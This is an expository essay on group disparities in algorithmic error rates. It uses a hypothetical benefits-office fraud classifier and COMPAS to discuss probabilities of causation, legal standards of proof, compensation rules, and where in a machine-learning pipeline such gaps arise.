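Here p1 is the error rate in the worse-served group and p0 the rate in the other group. For error rates of 6% and 2%, the result is two thirds. For the COMPAS false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, it is about 48%, so about 384 of the 805 black defendants whom the tool wrongly labelled high-risk count as excess errors.

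Epidemiologists use fractions like this to estimate how much of a disease is due to an exposure such as radiation, and expert witnesses have used them in court. The relative risk is p1 divided by p0. When it is above 2, the excess fraction is above one half, which seems to show that the exposure more likely than not caused a given person's illness. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 ruling about people who developed the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof. Group A's relative risk of 3 would pass this test, while the relative risk of 1.9 for black defendants under COMPAS would narrowly fail it.

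Treating a fraction of a group's cases as one person's probability is risky. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls doing so without qualification one of the most common errors experts make, and says it now appears in precedents and legislation. To use the two-thirds figure, a claimant has to assume that she resembles a random draw from the 600, and make three more assumptions about the comparison between the groups.

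The groups have to be comparable, meaning that B's rate shows what A's rate would have been without whatever she is blaming. If she blames membership and the groups merely happen to differ in earnings, the excess fraction is still two thirds, but the true probability is zero. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a correction for such cases, which is exact if membership never protects anyone from an error:

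probability = (p1 − p0)/p1 + (p0 − q)/s

In this formula, q is the error rate the two groups combined would have had if everyone had been a member of B, and s is the share of people in the two groups who are in A and misclassified. If membership makes no difference, q is the pooled rate of 4%. The 600 misclassified members of A are 3% of the 20,000 honest claimants, so s is 3%. The correction is therefore (2 − 4)/3, or minus two thirds, and the probability is zero.

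The correction can also go the other way. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man has died after taking a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who went without, so the excess fraction is 12.5%. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users do, because terminally ill patients avoid the drug. By the experiment's figures, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability that it killed the man is therefore 100%, eight times the estimate from the experiment alone.

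Nobody can randomly assign people to group A or group B, but the office could run its present classifier and a fairer one on the same 10,000 files. It could then compare results for the same claimants, which is a good reason to ask how a person would have been classified if the disparity were removed, rather than if their group membership were changed.

The claimant also needs the right baseline. The office already has group B's figure of 2%, but perhaps no available model could have achieved that for group A. If the best alternative would have had an error rate of 3% in A, the excess fraction is one half, and if no alternative could have improved on 6%, it is zero. Choosing the baseline means deciding how well the office should have done, so a statistician can't choose it alone.

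The remaining assumption is that the disparity protected nobody.

### People the disparity protected

The 400 excess errors are a net figure. A new classifier with a 2% error rate in A would wrongly flag 200 people, but they need not all be among the 600 whom the old classifier wrongly flagged. The new classifier would clear 400 of the 600 if all 200 are among them, and all 600 if none are. So at least 400 people, and perhaps all 600, lost their money because the office used the old classifier rather than the new one.

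Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both did in fact occur. If the groups are comparable, it lies between these limits:

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The lower limit is the excess fraction, or zero if that is negative. It equals the true probability only when the disparity protects nobody from misclassification. Tian and Pearl therefore consider the courts' relative-risk threshold of 2 conservative. For group A, the probability is between two thirds and 1.

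The upper limit on the share of errors caused by group membership falls below 100% only when the two groups' error rates add up to more than 100%. Suppose a system misclassified 80% of one group and 40% of another. At the lower rate, it would classify 60 of every 100 people in the first group correctly. So at most 60 of the 80 people it misclassified, or 75%, could have been misclassified because of their group membership.

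Comparing the classifier with the old caseworkers shows how badly the excess fraction can mislead. The caseworkers had a higher error rate, so the excess fraction for having used the classifier is negative, and the lower limit is zero. Yet if the caseworkers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, 510 of the 600 would have kept their money under the old system. The classifier harmed those 510 people, even though it protected many more.

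A better formula cannot get around this, because Tian and Pearl's limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves sharp limits for any number of discrete causes and outcomes. An office that deals with five groups instead of two, and can pay, delay or stop a claim, would face the same kind of uncertainty.

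More data about the claimants can help. *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) divides people into subgroups by their other characteristics, finds the limits for each subgroup and then combines them. Suppose half the honest claimants in each group live in towns and half in the country, and that town claimants in A are comparable with town claimants in B, and country claimants in A with country claimants in B.

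| Wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Country | 100 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 |
| All honest claimants | 600 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |

In the towns, at least 450 of the 500 errors for group A are due to the gap. In the country, group A does better than group B, so the minimum there is zero. The finer comparison therefore raises the minimum share of group A's 600 misclassified members who were misclassified because of the gap from two thirds to 75%, or 450 people. For a claimant in a town, the probability of having been misclassified for that reason is now at least 90%, while a claimant in the country can prove nothing from these figures.

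*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives a different reason why the excess fraction may be too low, which applies even if an exposure protects nobody. In its example, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, when 18 would have done so anyway. The excess fraction is 25%. If the radiation gave six people the disease and affected no one else, it caused 25% of the cases. But if it brought on every case five years early, it harmed all 24 patients. Only the six who fell ill in the last five years count as excess, because the others would have had leukaemia by the end of the period anyway. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so a larger study would not show which one happened.

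The same confusion could arise at a benefits office that runs its classifier every month. Suppose the classifier wrongly stopped a claimant's payments in March, and a fairer one would have wrongly stopped them in December. A count taken at the end of the year would not include her case among the excess errors, because both classifiers would have stopped her payments by then, even though the disparity left her without the money for nine more months.

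A low excess fraction is weak evidence against a claim. *Epidemiological evidence in law* makes this point about a South Korean Supreme Court case on smokers with lung cancer. A relative risk above 2 can show that smoking probably caused a typical plaintiff's disease, but one below 2 doesn't show that smoking probably didn't cause it. Likewise, the 48% excess fraction for COMPAS does not prove that most of the 805 black defendants would have received the wrong label anyway.

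### Equal error rates

If both groups have the same error rate, the excess fraction is zero, but the system may still have misclassified some people because of their group. The excess fraction is only the lower limit on the share of errors caused by group membership. If the shared error rate is 50% or less, the upper limit is 100%.

Imagine a classifier that treats large cash deposits as suspicious only for members of A, and long gaps between jobs as suspicious only for members of B. In each group, 4% of honest claimants have large cash deposits, another 4% have long gaps, and nobody has both. The classifier wrongly flags 400 people in each group. None of them would have been flagged in the other group, so all 800 can say they lost their money because of their group membership. An auditor who only compared the rates of wrongful flags would find nothing wrong, because the rate is 4% in both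 groups.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* describes a less extreme case, in which a biased jury has the same overall rate of false conviction for black and white defendants. The jury convicted 6 of the 20 innocent black defendants who faced strong evidence, but would have convicted only 2 at the rate for white defendants. If the defendants are otherwise comparable, it convicted at least 4 of the 6 because of their race.

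### Paying in full or in proportion

Suppose a court accepts that groups A and B are comparable, that 2% is the right baseline, and that each of the 600 has a two-thirds probability of having been misclassified because of group membership. In civil cases, courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Each of the 600 claims meets that standard, so the office pays each person €3,000. The total is €1.8 million, which is €600,000 more than the excess errors cost.

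Suppose the error rate in A had been 3%. The classifier would have wrongly flagged 300 people there, 100 more than at B's rate. For each of the 300, the probability of having been misclassified because of group membership would be one third. None would pass the test, so the office would pay nothing, although the 100 excess errors would have cost €300,000.

Rosenberg (1984), in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, proposed a rule to avoid such results. He was concerned with products such as asbestos, which cause diseases that people can often get in other ways, so few plaintiffs can prove what made them ill. Under his proportionality rule, a manufacturer is liable for the share of all injuries attributable to its product. The benefits office would likewise owe each person their loss multiplied by the excess fraction.

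| | 6% against 2% | 3% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged in group A | 600 | 300 |
| Excess errors | 400 | 100 |
| Loss from excess errors | €1.2 million | €300,000 |
| "More likely than not" | €3,000 each, €1.8 million in total | Nothing |
| Proportional rule | €2,000 each, €1.2 million in total | €1,000 each, €300,000 in total |

The proportional rule makes the office pay what the excess errors cost, which gives it a steady reason to reduce them. Under the other rule, an office with a 4% error rate in A pays nothing, because the probability is exactly one half and the rule requires more than that. At 4.1% it pays for all 410 errors, or €1.23 million. An office can therefore let the disparity continue for years without paying, as long as the worse rate is no more than twice the better one.

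The proportional rule, though, never pays an individual claimant the right amount. If the gap cost 400 of the 600 their money, each of those 400 receives €1,000 too little, and each of the other 200 receives €2,000 too much, for a total error of €800,000. The "more likely than not" rule pays the 400 correctly and overpays the 200 by €3,000 each, for a total error of €600,000. At 3% against 2%, the total error is €300,000 under "more likely than not" and €400,000 under the proportional rule. So a court that cares most about paying each person the right amount has some reason to keep the traditional rule. But that rule's errors all favour one side, and at 3% against 2% the claimants bear all of them.

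The American politician Orrin Hatch had proposed paying each radiation victim the attributable fraction of a full award. Greenland and Robins also object that this doesn't settle which fraction to use. If everyone whose illness came early counts as a victim, paying the excess fraction gives them too little, and nobody can calculate the larger fraction without strong assumptions about how the disease develops. The €1.2 million is likewise only a minimum if the disparity protected some people or brought some errors forward.

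The shares of a loss attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Greenland and Robins point out that some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos, so each exposure counts as a cause of the same cases. The benefits office might have bought poor data on group A from one firm and a badly designed model from another, and the 400 excess errors might have happened only because it used both. Each firm would then be responsible for two thirds of each loss, and a claimant who collected from both would receive €4,000 for a loss of €3,000. Greenland and Robins regard how the firms should divide the bill as a legal question rather than a scientific one.

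According to Puppe and Wright (2016), courts have tried two kinds of second-best justice, proportional liability and a presumption of causation, when causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove. Under the second, a court could presume that the disparity cost each of the 600 their money unless the office shows that a fairer classifier would have flagged the same person. This seems reasonable because the office has the files and the software, and the claimants have neither.

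### Evidence about other people

Both a claimant and the office might object that all these calculations are about other people. The two-thirds figure comes from counting errors among 20,000 claimants and isn't based on anything specific to her.

In a well-known example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a taxi weaving across the road late at night forces Mrs Smith into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. She cannot see the taxi's colour. Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town that night, and Green Cab runs the others. So there is a 60% chance that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident, which is apparently enough for a civil court. Yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments, and philosophers have proposed many explanations for it.

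Thomson thinks the evidence lacks the right causal connection with the accident. If a witness had seen a red taxi, the taxi's color would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. The number of red taxis in town explains neither the accident nor what a witness saw. She compares this with telling a friend who holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, "I know you are going to lose." This is 95% likely to be true, but the speaker doesn't know that the friend will lose, and would wrong him by encouraging him to throw the tickets away. Similarly, if a court found against Red Cab on these figures and Red Cab was to blame, the court would have been right only by luck.

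Defenders of statistics reply that eyewitnesses are often less reliable than good figures. Thomson agrees, but thinks this misses the point, because individualised evidence matters for a reason other than making the conclusion more probable. The objection therefore applies to the benefits office even if its figures are excellent. The probability of two thirds is the same for a claimant whom the disparity harmed and for one whom the classifier would have flagged anyway.

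But Thomson doesn't reject all statistics. In another of her examples, a man says that an organisation refused him a job because of his race, and shows that the racial make-up of its staff differs greatly from the local population's. She counts this as individualised evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal. The gap between 6% and 2% may likewise point to a common cause, such as a lower threshold for group A, which could explain both the gap and a particular claimant's flag.

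A lower threshold for group A would explain why someone who scored between the two thresholds was flagged, but not why someone who scored above both was. The gap in error rates is evidence that something went wrong for group A, but the claimant still needs her own score to show that it went wrong for her. Thomson's job applicant faces the same problem, since an unprejudiced employer might also have turned the applicant down.

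The benefits office's case also differs from Red Cab's because nobody doubts who made the errors. A verdict against Red Cab may make an innocent company pay. The benefits office did run the classifier, and if the comparison between the groups is sound, it certainly made at least 400 excess errors. A court can order it to pay €1.2 million on a proportional basis without finding that the disparity harmed any particular claimant. Which claimants receive too much or too little depends partly on luck, but the office deserves to pay regardless.

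Thomson would probably not accept this as a reason to pay anyone in full. In a second case of hers, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson independently fires five. One pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is obviously guilty of something, but Thomson thinks it would be wrong to convict him of murder because of a 95% chance that the pellet was his, since being at fault is not the same as having caused this death. That is a good argument against presenting each of the 600 as a proven victim of the disparity, but not against charging the office for the total.

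Without averaging, victims in mass claims may receive no payment at all. Critics say that class actions ignore differences between victims' individual risks, but Rosenberg (1987) argues in *Class Actions for Mass Torts* that case-by-case trials are so expensive that they shut out many victims and greatly reduce what the others recover. Few people would pay a statistician to help them recover €3,000, for example. Most mass claims settle anyway, and lawyers base the settlements on relatively few trial results, so much of the averaging happens whether or not a court approves of it.

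The benefits office has better evidence than Mrs Smith can get. It can look up each claimant's score and the reasons for it, and if it has a fairer classifier, it can run her file through that too. A court should ask for this evidence before relying on the two-thirds figure. If the office refuses or has deleted the records, it has little ground to object that she has only statistics.

### The error and the disparity

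The claimant may not need to prove anything about group A to get her money back. She was entitled to the benefit, the flag was wrong, and the office kept €3,000 that belonged to her. It owes her that sum whether the cause was the disparity, her earnings or bad luck. The 200 misclassified people in group B have the same claim. A rule that pays only for excess errors would give them nothing, and the proportional rule would leave each misclassified person in A €1,000 short.

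A system that errs equally often for every group can still do people serious harm. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Locking people up for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, however evenly the errors are spread. In another of his examples, a tool that rated job applicants from videos gave much higher scores to the same video after someone added a bookshelf to the background. He thinks it demeans applicants to make their prospects depend on performing for such software, whatever their race or sex. He also cites governments that have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and without any chance to appeal.

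Narayanan argues that we can object to how a system treats people relative to one another, or to its failure to give anyone what the state owes them. In the benefits office, a claim based on the error is an objection of the second kind. The claimant has to show that the flag was wrong and what she lost because of it, and the office has to correct the record and compensate her for the loss. A claim based on the disparity is relative. Someone in A has to show that the office tolerated a gap it could have avoided, and if she wants money for that, she also has to show that the gap probably affected her.

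Separating the group's claim from individual claims prevents double payment. If the office refunds everyone it misclassified, it pays 800 people a total of €2.4 million. That includes the €1.2 million lost through excess errors, so group A cannot claim that amount again because of the disparity. It can still ask why the gap existed and demand that the office fix it. The disparity may also help people recover losses beyond the €3,000 each, such as late fees and loan interest. A court may award those only if the office was at fault, and an avoidable gap is evidence of fault.

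Group membership matters much more when a mistake alone gives a person little to claim. An employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant usually doesn't owe her the job, since employers are generally free to misjudge people. If the software would have accepted her as a member of another group, she may have a case for discrimination, but she would have to prove it. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants from one group and 2% from a comparable group. At least a third of those wrongly rejected from the first group would have been accepted as members of the second. But a court that relied on these rates and required each applicant to show that discrimination was "more likely than not" would reject all their claims, including the valid ones.

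## Where in the pipeline a group disparity is produced

A member of group A who complains that the office tolerated an avoidable gap needs to know where the gap came from. Error rates of 6% for group A and 2% for group B could result from caseworkers' bad records of past fraud, or from developers' choice of a model that fits group B better. They could also result from a lack of information that nobody could have supplied, in which case perhaps nobody is at fault.

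### The target and the labels

Developers first choose the target, the outcome the system will predict. They often cannot measure what they care about, so they use something close to it instead. One widely used medical algorithm relied on patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recount that it gave black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. They suggest that black patients had used less care in the past, so their recorded costs understated their needs.

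The benefits office could make a similar mistake by predicting overpayments instead of fraud. Suppose it often overpays people with irregular earnings because their employers report wages late. A classifier that looks for overpayments would then flag many honest people with irregular earnings, who are more common in group A.

Someone must also label the past cases from which the system learns. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used American survey data to train a model that estimates the risk of diabetes. When they used only doctors' diagnoses as labels, the model underestimated the risk for everyone, but most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They knew this because everyone in the survey had also taken a blood test. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis, so the model had probably learned in part to predict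 who goes to the doctor.

Caseworkers in the benefits office might have recorded a late form as fraud when it came from group A and as a mistake when it came from group B. The classifier would learn their double standard, and an auditor who relied on their labels would count some of its wrong fraud flags as correct.

Bad labels for one group may not lead to more errors about that group if the model can't easily tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment with medical images in which researchers marked a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy before training their models. When the groups were hard enough to tell apart from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models could learn the right pattern from the other group's correct labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy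 fell for the mislabelled group. Removing group membership from the data therefore gives little protection against bad labels if a model can infer membership from the rest of a person's record.

### The people and features in the data

A system trained on few examples from a group tends to make more errors for that group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which leading speech recognition systems made twice as many errors for black speakers as for white speakers, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from black speakers. They consider this gap informative because there is little reason to expect one group's speech to be much harder to transcribe. Groups often do differ in risk, so a gap in error rates is harder to interpret in risk assessment.

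Even if the data include enough people from each group, the recorded features may be less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters, for example, measure blood oxygen through the skin. In a study that Roy and colleagues summarise, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in black patients as in white ones. A model that relies on these readings will tend to repeat the error, however carefully its developers train it.

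Developers can also cause errors by leaving a feature out. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left out race and ethnicity, their model estimated the diabetes risk of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 at about 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which screening becomes worthwhile. The actual rate among such patients was close to 2%. With this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Designers who leave out race are still responsible for the missed screenings, even if they mean to treat everyone alike.

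### Training, selection, thresholds and drift

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce the total number of errors across all cases. Suppose 9,000 training cases come from group B and 1,000 from group A. A change that lowers the error rate by one percentage point in B and raises it by five points in A removes 90 errors and adds 50. The total falls by 40, so training will favour the change.

Developers then choose among finished models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites research on model multiplicity, which finds that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. One model might wrongly flag 600 people in A and 200 in B, and another 400 in each. A supplier that compares only the total errors could pick either model by chance. With little extra work, it could count the errors in each group and let the office make an informed choice.

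Because of infra-marginality, a common threshold can produce unequal error rates even when no one has made a mistake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find that if doctors screen everyone whose diabetes risk is above 1.5%, the doctors miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. To bring both rates to 0.7%, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, so the doctors have good reason to accept the gap. The benefits office could defend its threshold in the same way only if a score meant the same thing in both groups and the office had considered the harm of a wrong flag when setting the threshold.

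Error rates can also diverge once a system is in use, which engineers call drift. If many members of group A begin working for delivery apps that pay by the day, a classifier trained on monthly wages may flag their records as suspicious. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method that first looks for subgroups whose results have become unacceptably worse, then tests which changes in the data could explain the decline. In experiments on real data, targeted fixes based on its results reduced the decline.

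Automatic alarms for drift can be unreliable. Roy and colleagues tested one on simulated patients and found that its false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which randomly generated set of patients they used than on the disease, so tuning the alarm on one set didn't make it reliable on another. The benefits office didn't cause the change in how people work, but it is responsible for checking whether its classifier is still accurate for them.

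### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) showed how to divide a gap in error rates by cause. If developers trained the same type of model many times, each on a different random sample of past cases, we could compare three predictions for each person: the one a particular model gives, the one most of the models give, and the best possible one based on the recorded features.

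Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible answers. If two claimants have identical files but only one cheated, no rule based on the files can get both right. Bias is the error that occurs when the usual answer of models trained on different samples differs from the best one, often because the type of model is too simple. It doesn't mean prejudice here. Variance is the error that occurs when a particular sample leads a model away from the usual answer.

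The gap in expected error between two groups is then a sum, ignoring its sign:

gap = (noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms in the formula can have negative weights. For example, if the models' usual prediction about a person is wrong, a model that departs from it is right, so variance reduces the error.

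Suppose the benefits office's 600 wrong flags in group A and 200 in group B are also the averages for models trained on many different samples. In group A, the best possible rule would wrongly flag 200 honest people, and every trained model flags them too. Every model also flags another 150 whom the best rule would clear. A further 1,000 are borderline cases, each flagged by one model in four, which adds 250 wrong flags on average. In group B, the best rule and every model wrongly flag 100 people, every model flags another 50 whom the best rule would clear, and 200 borderline cases add an average of 50.

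| Average number wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 200 | 100 | 1 point |
| Bias | 150 | 50 | 1 point |
| Variance | 250 | 50 | 2 points |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 4 points |

Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples of the data they have. They can also add data and watch the error rate fall. Chen and colleagues found that the fall usually follows a simple curve:

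error rate = αn^(−β) + δ

In this formula, n is the number of training cases, α is the scale of the removable error, β is how fast that error shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is one half, four times as many cases would halve the removable error. The benefits office's false positive rates would fall from 6% to 4.75% in A and from 2% to 1.75% in B, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to 3. With unlimited data and the same type of model, the gap would still be 2 points.

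Separating noise from bias is much harder. No method is sure to work without assumptions about the data, though developers can roughly estimate noise by checking how often very similar cases have different outcomes. Comparing two types of model on the same data is easier. The noise is the same for both, so it cancels out, and developers can see whether a more flexible model has less bias for group A.

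Chen and colleagues tested on real data whether a larger training set narrows the gap in error rates between groups. In a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. For a model that predicted book ratings, they thought that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely.

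A group's share of the data did not always explain how accurate the model was for that group. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and this variation could help developers decide where to look for missing information.

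The three parts suggest different failings. If variance is higher in group A, somebody could probably have collected more cases from A. If bias is higher, the developers could have tried a model that suited A better. If noise is higher, neither remedy is enough, and the office needs to record something new about people. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the expected gap without new information or added bias or variance. The best possible rule errs only because of noise, so developers could equalize its error rates only by making it worse for someone.

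But the decomposition assumes that the labels are right, and Chen and colleagues leave historical bias in labels outside their scope. If caseworkers had recorded honest mistakes in group A as fraud, a classifier that repeated their judgements would seem accurate. An office could find no gap in noise, bias or variance while still accusing honest people.

### Uncertainty and unequal averages

Some gaps arise even when the labels and the model are good. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) considers a lender who uses financial data to estimate each applicant's ability to repay. The lender doesn't see the applicant's group and makes the best estimate the data allow. If one group has a lower average ability to repay, its creditworthy members will tend to get lower scores than equally creditworthy members of the other group.

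This is because an estimate from incomplete data falls somewhere between the truth and an average. In Reich's model, which assumes that scores and errors follow bell curves and that the financial data explain the whole difference between the groups, the expected score is:

expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. Suppose two groups have average abilities of 0 and −1, and γ is one half for both. If one applicant from each group has a true ability of 1, they can expect scores of 0.5 and 0. With a cutoff of 0.25, the lender would typically accept the first and refuse the second. The lender doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to, but the group average still affects the score because people in the second group tend to have less income and more debt. If the lender got better data on the second group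 and raised its γ to 0.8, the second applicant's expected score would be 0.6.

In the benefits office, a high score marks someone as suspicious, so the effect is reversed. If fraud is more common in group A, and irregular earnings account for the difference, honest people in A will tend to look more suspicious than honest people in B. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly concludes that even the best predictor for each subgroup may not perform equally well across subgroups.

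Reich also proves what it would take to give creditworthy people in both groups the same chance of a loan. For each group:

share of creditworthy people accepted = share of accepted people who repay × (share accepted ÷ share creditworthy)

The lender has to either predict more accurately for the lower group or accept more of its members relative to how many are creditworthy. One way to accept more is to lower the cutoff for that group, as in affirmative action. Reich prefers to collect more data about the group, and calls this "affirmative information".

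Reich compared using a lower cutoff for less educated loan applicants with using richer data about them. The study drew on an American survey and treated paying rent, mortgage and utilities as a stand-in for repaying a loan. About 93% of people with more than a high school education had paid, compared with 89% of the others. Among people who went on to pay, a model that used only assets, debt and income accepted a smaller share of the less educated, whatever the cutoff. Reich then simulated a lender that adjusts its cutoffs to protect its profits. When this lender had to use a lower cutoff for less educated applicants, it accepted fewer creditworthy people with more education. Richer data on less educated applicants avoided this, and usually helped them more than the lower cutoff did.

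The extra data cost money, though, and help less when the lender accepts nearly everyone. The data also included people's food security, family structure and use of social programmes. If the benefits office collected the same kind of data, honest people in group A would have to reveal more of their private lives than people in group B to be treated equally well.

### Whether the errors were inevitable

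In the numerical example, noise accounts for 200 of group A's 600 wrong flags and for 100 of its 400 excess errors. At most, the benefits office can excuse these errors by saying that a statistical system will always flag some honest people. More data or a better model could have prevented at least some of the rest. The office may have had good reasons not to pay for these improvements, but then it should give those reasons instead of saying that some errors are inevitable.

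Reich's result strengthens the excuse, because it shows that a careful office could have unequal error rates through no fault in its model. But the result holds only for the information the office had. Nobody can know for certain today whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, but a claimant has already either cheated or not, and the office may be able to find out from a wage slip or a phone call. Much of the noise in fraud detection therefore comes from questions the office chose not to ask. It may have wanted to save money or respect claimants' privacy, and both can be good reasons.

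The office also chose what to do about its uncertainty. Even if nobody could have improved the classifier, the office could have checked each flag before taking €3,000 from anyone. It had reason to plan for wrong flags because they were inevitable.

The office could less easily use the excuse selectively if it had to say in advance how well it expected the classifier to work for each group. Cooper and colleagues note that developers must define their expectations rigorously to design for robustness, which means that a model behaves as expected even in unusual conditions. The office would then have to explain the other 3 points if it had predicted a 3% rate for group A, or why it went ahead if it had predicted 6%.

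### Tracing a gap to a stage

Auditors usually look for disparities in a system's final decisions, where they may have too little data to find them. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos and tested it at three stages on the same 790 clips. It wrongly flagged 8.7% of harmless English clips, 9.9% of harmless Vietnamese clips and 16.7% of harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify. But the last group had only 12 clips, and the classifier flagged two of them. The differences could easily have been due to chance. With so few clips, the gap between the unidentified and English clips would have had to be roughly 36 to 41 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

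A disparity also appeared earlier in the pipeline. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The typical English clip kept 76.2% of its text and the typical Vietnamese clip 57.4%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Subasi and Chudziak attribute it to the software splitting Vietnamese into 6.9% more pieces per character than English. That seems too little to explain the whole difference, so Vietnamese clips may also have contained somewhat more text, although the difference in length was not significant.

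Subasi and Chudziak point out that an engineer could change the limit in an afternoon, but they did not retrain the classifier with a higher limit, so they don't know whether the lost text changed any decision. Examining the earlier stage can show who made a questionable choice, but a Vietnamese user complaining about a wrong flag still needs evidence that the choice affected the flags.

Tools meant to identify the cause of a gap can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues created artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of each disparity, and built a test to determine whether that cause was bad labels or features that act as proxies for group membership. The test was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. Auditors of real systems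 rarely have a reliable list, so when a test finds that the model is not responsible, the reason may be an error in the list.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* tries to separate what a model adds from what was already in the data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the COMPAS data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a simple model trained on these data. A model can exaggerate a difference by giving everyone of a certain type the most common label for that type. If 60% of one type and 40% of another have a high-risk label, the model may label everyone of the first type high-risk and nobody of the second.

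These figures compare how often people get a high-risk rating, not how often the rating is wrong. The model is a stand-in for COMPAS, whose exact workings are secret, and the ratings in its training data are COMPAS scores. The result therefore shows that a new model can amplify a disparity in the ratings it is trained on, but not how much of the original disparity COMPAS created.

### When different firms supply the parts

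The benefits office may have bought its wage data from one firm and its classifier from another, which may have adapted a third firm's base model. This is also a problem of many hands, but here contracts and trade secrets separate the parties. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation on hiring software and found that parts that seem fair separately can discriminate when an employer combines them.

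Suppose one firm's tool for matching wage records loses one record in ten, whoever the record belongs to, and another firm's classifier flags any claimant with a missing record as suspicious. Claimants who have had one employer have a 10% chance of a missing record, while irregular earners who have had four have a 34% chance of at least one. The classifier therefore flags these irregular earners more than three times as often. Neither firm would find this disparity by testing its own product, because the matching tool is equally accurate for every record and the classifier treats every missing record alike.

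Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare systems built from several suppliers' components to a blended soup, because the ingredients are hard to separate afterwards. A firm may not even know how the components are related. If the data it uses to adapt a base model overlap with that model's training data, the adapted model may be too confident about some people. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that such overlaps can make scores less reliable for particular subpopulations, and that firms further down the chain will struggle to notice unless their suppliers disclose how they built their systems.

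Explanations also get worse as they pass from firm to firm. Hopkins and colleagues studied chains in which each firm explains its own model and the last firm combines the explanations. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small models and artificial data, changing a decision would have taken more effort for people who followed the combined explanation than for people who had an explanation of the whole system. If a claimant in group A asked which features had made her look suspicious, every firm could answer honestly and the combined explanation could still mislead her.

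A firm at the end of the pipeline may be unable to repair what another firm did earlier. Hopkins and colleagues found that when the developer of a base model imposes one standard of fairness, a firm that adapts the model can undo that standard only by giving up something else it wants. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore argues that providers should study how their decisions affect later results, but concedes that researchers still understand these effects poorly.

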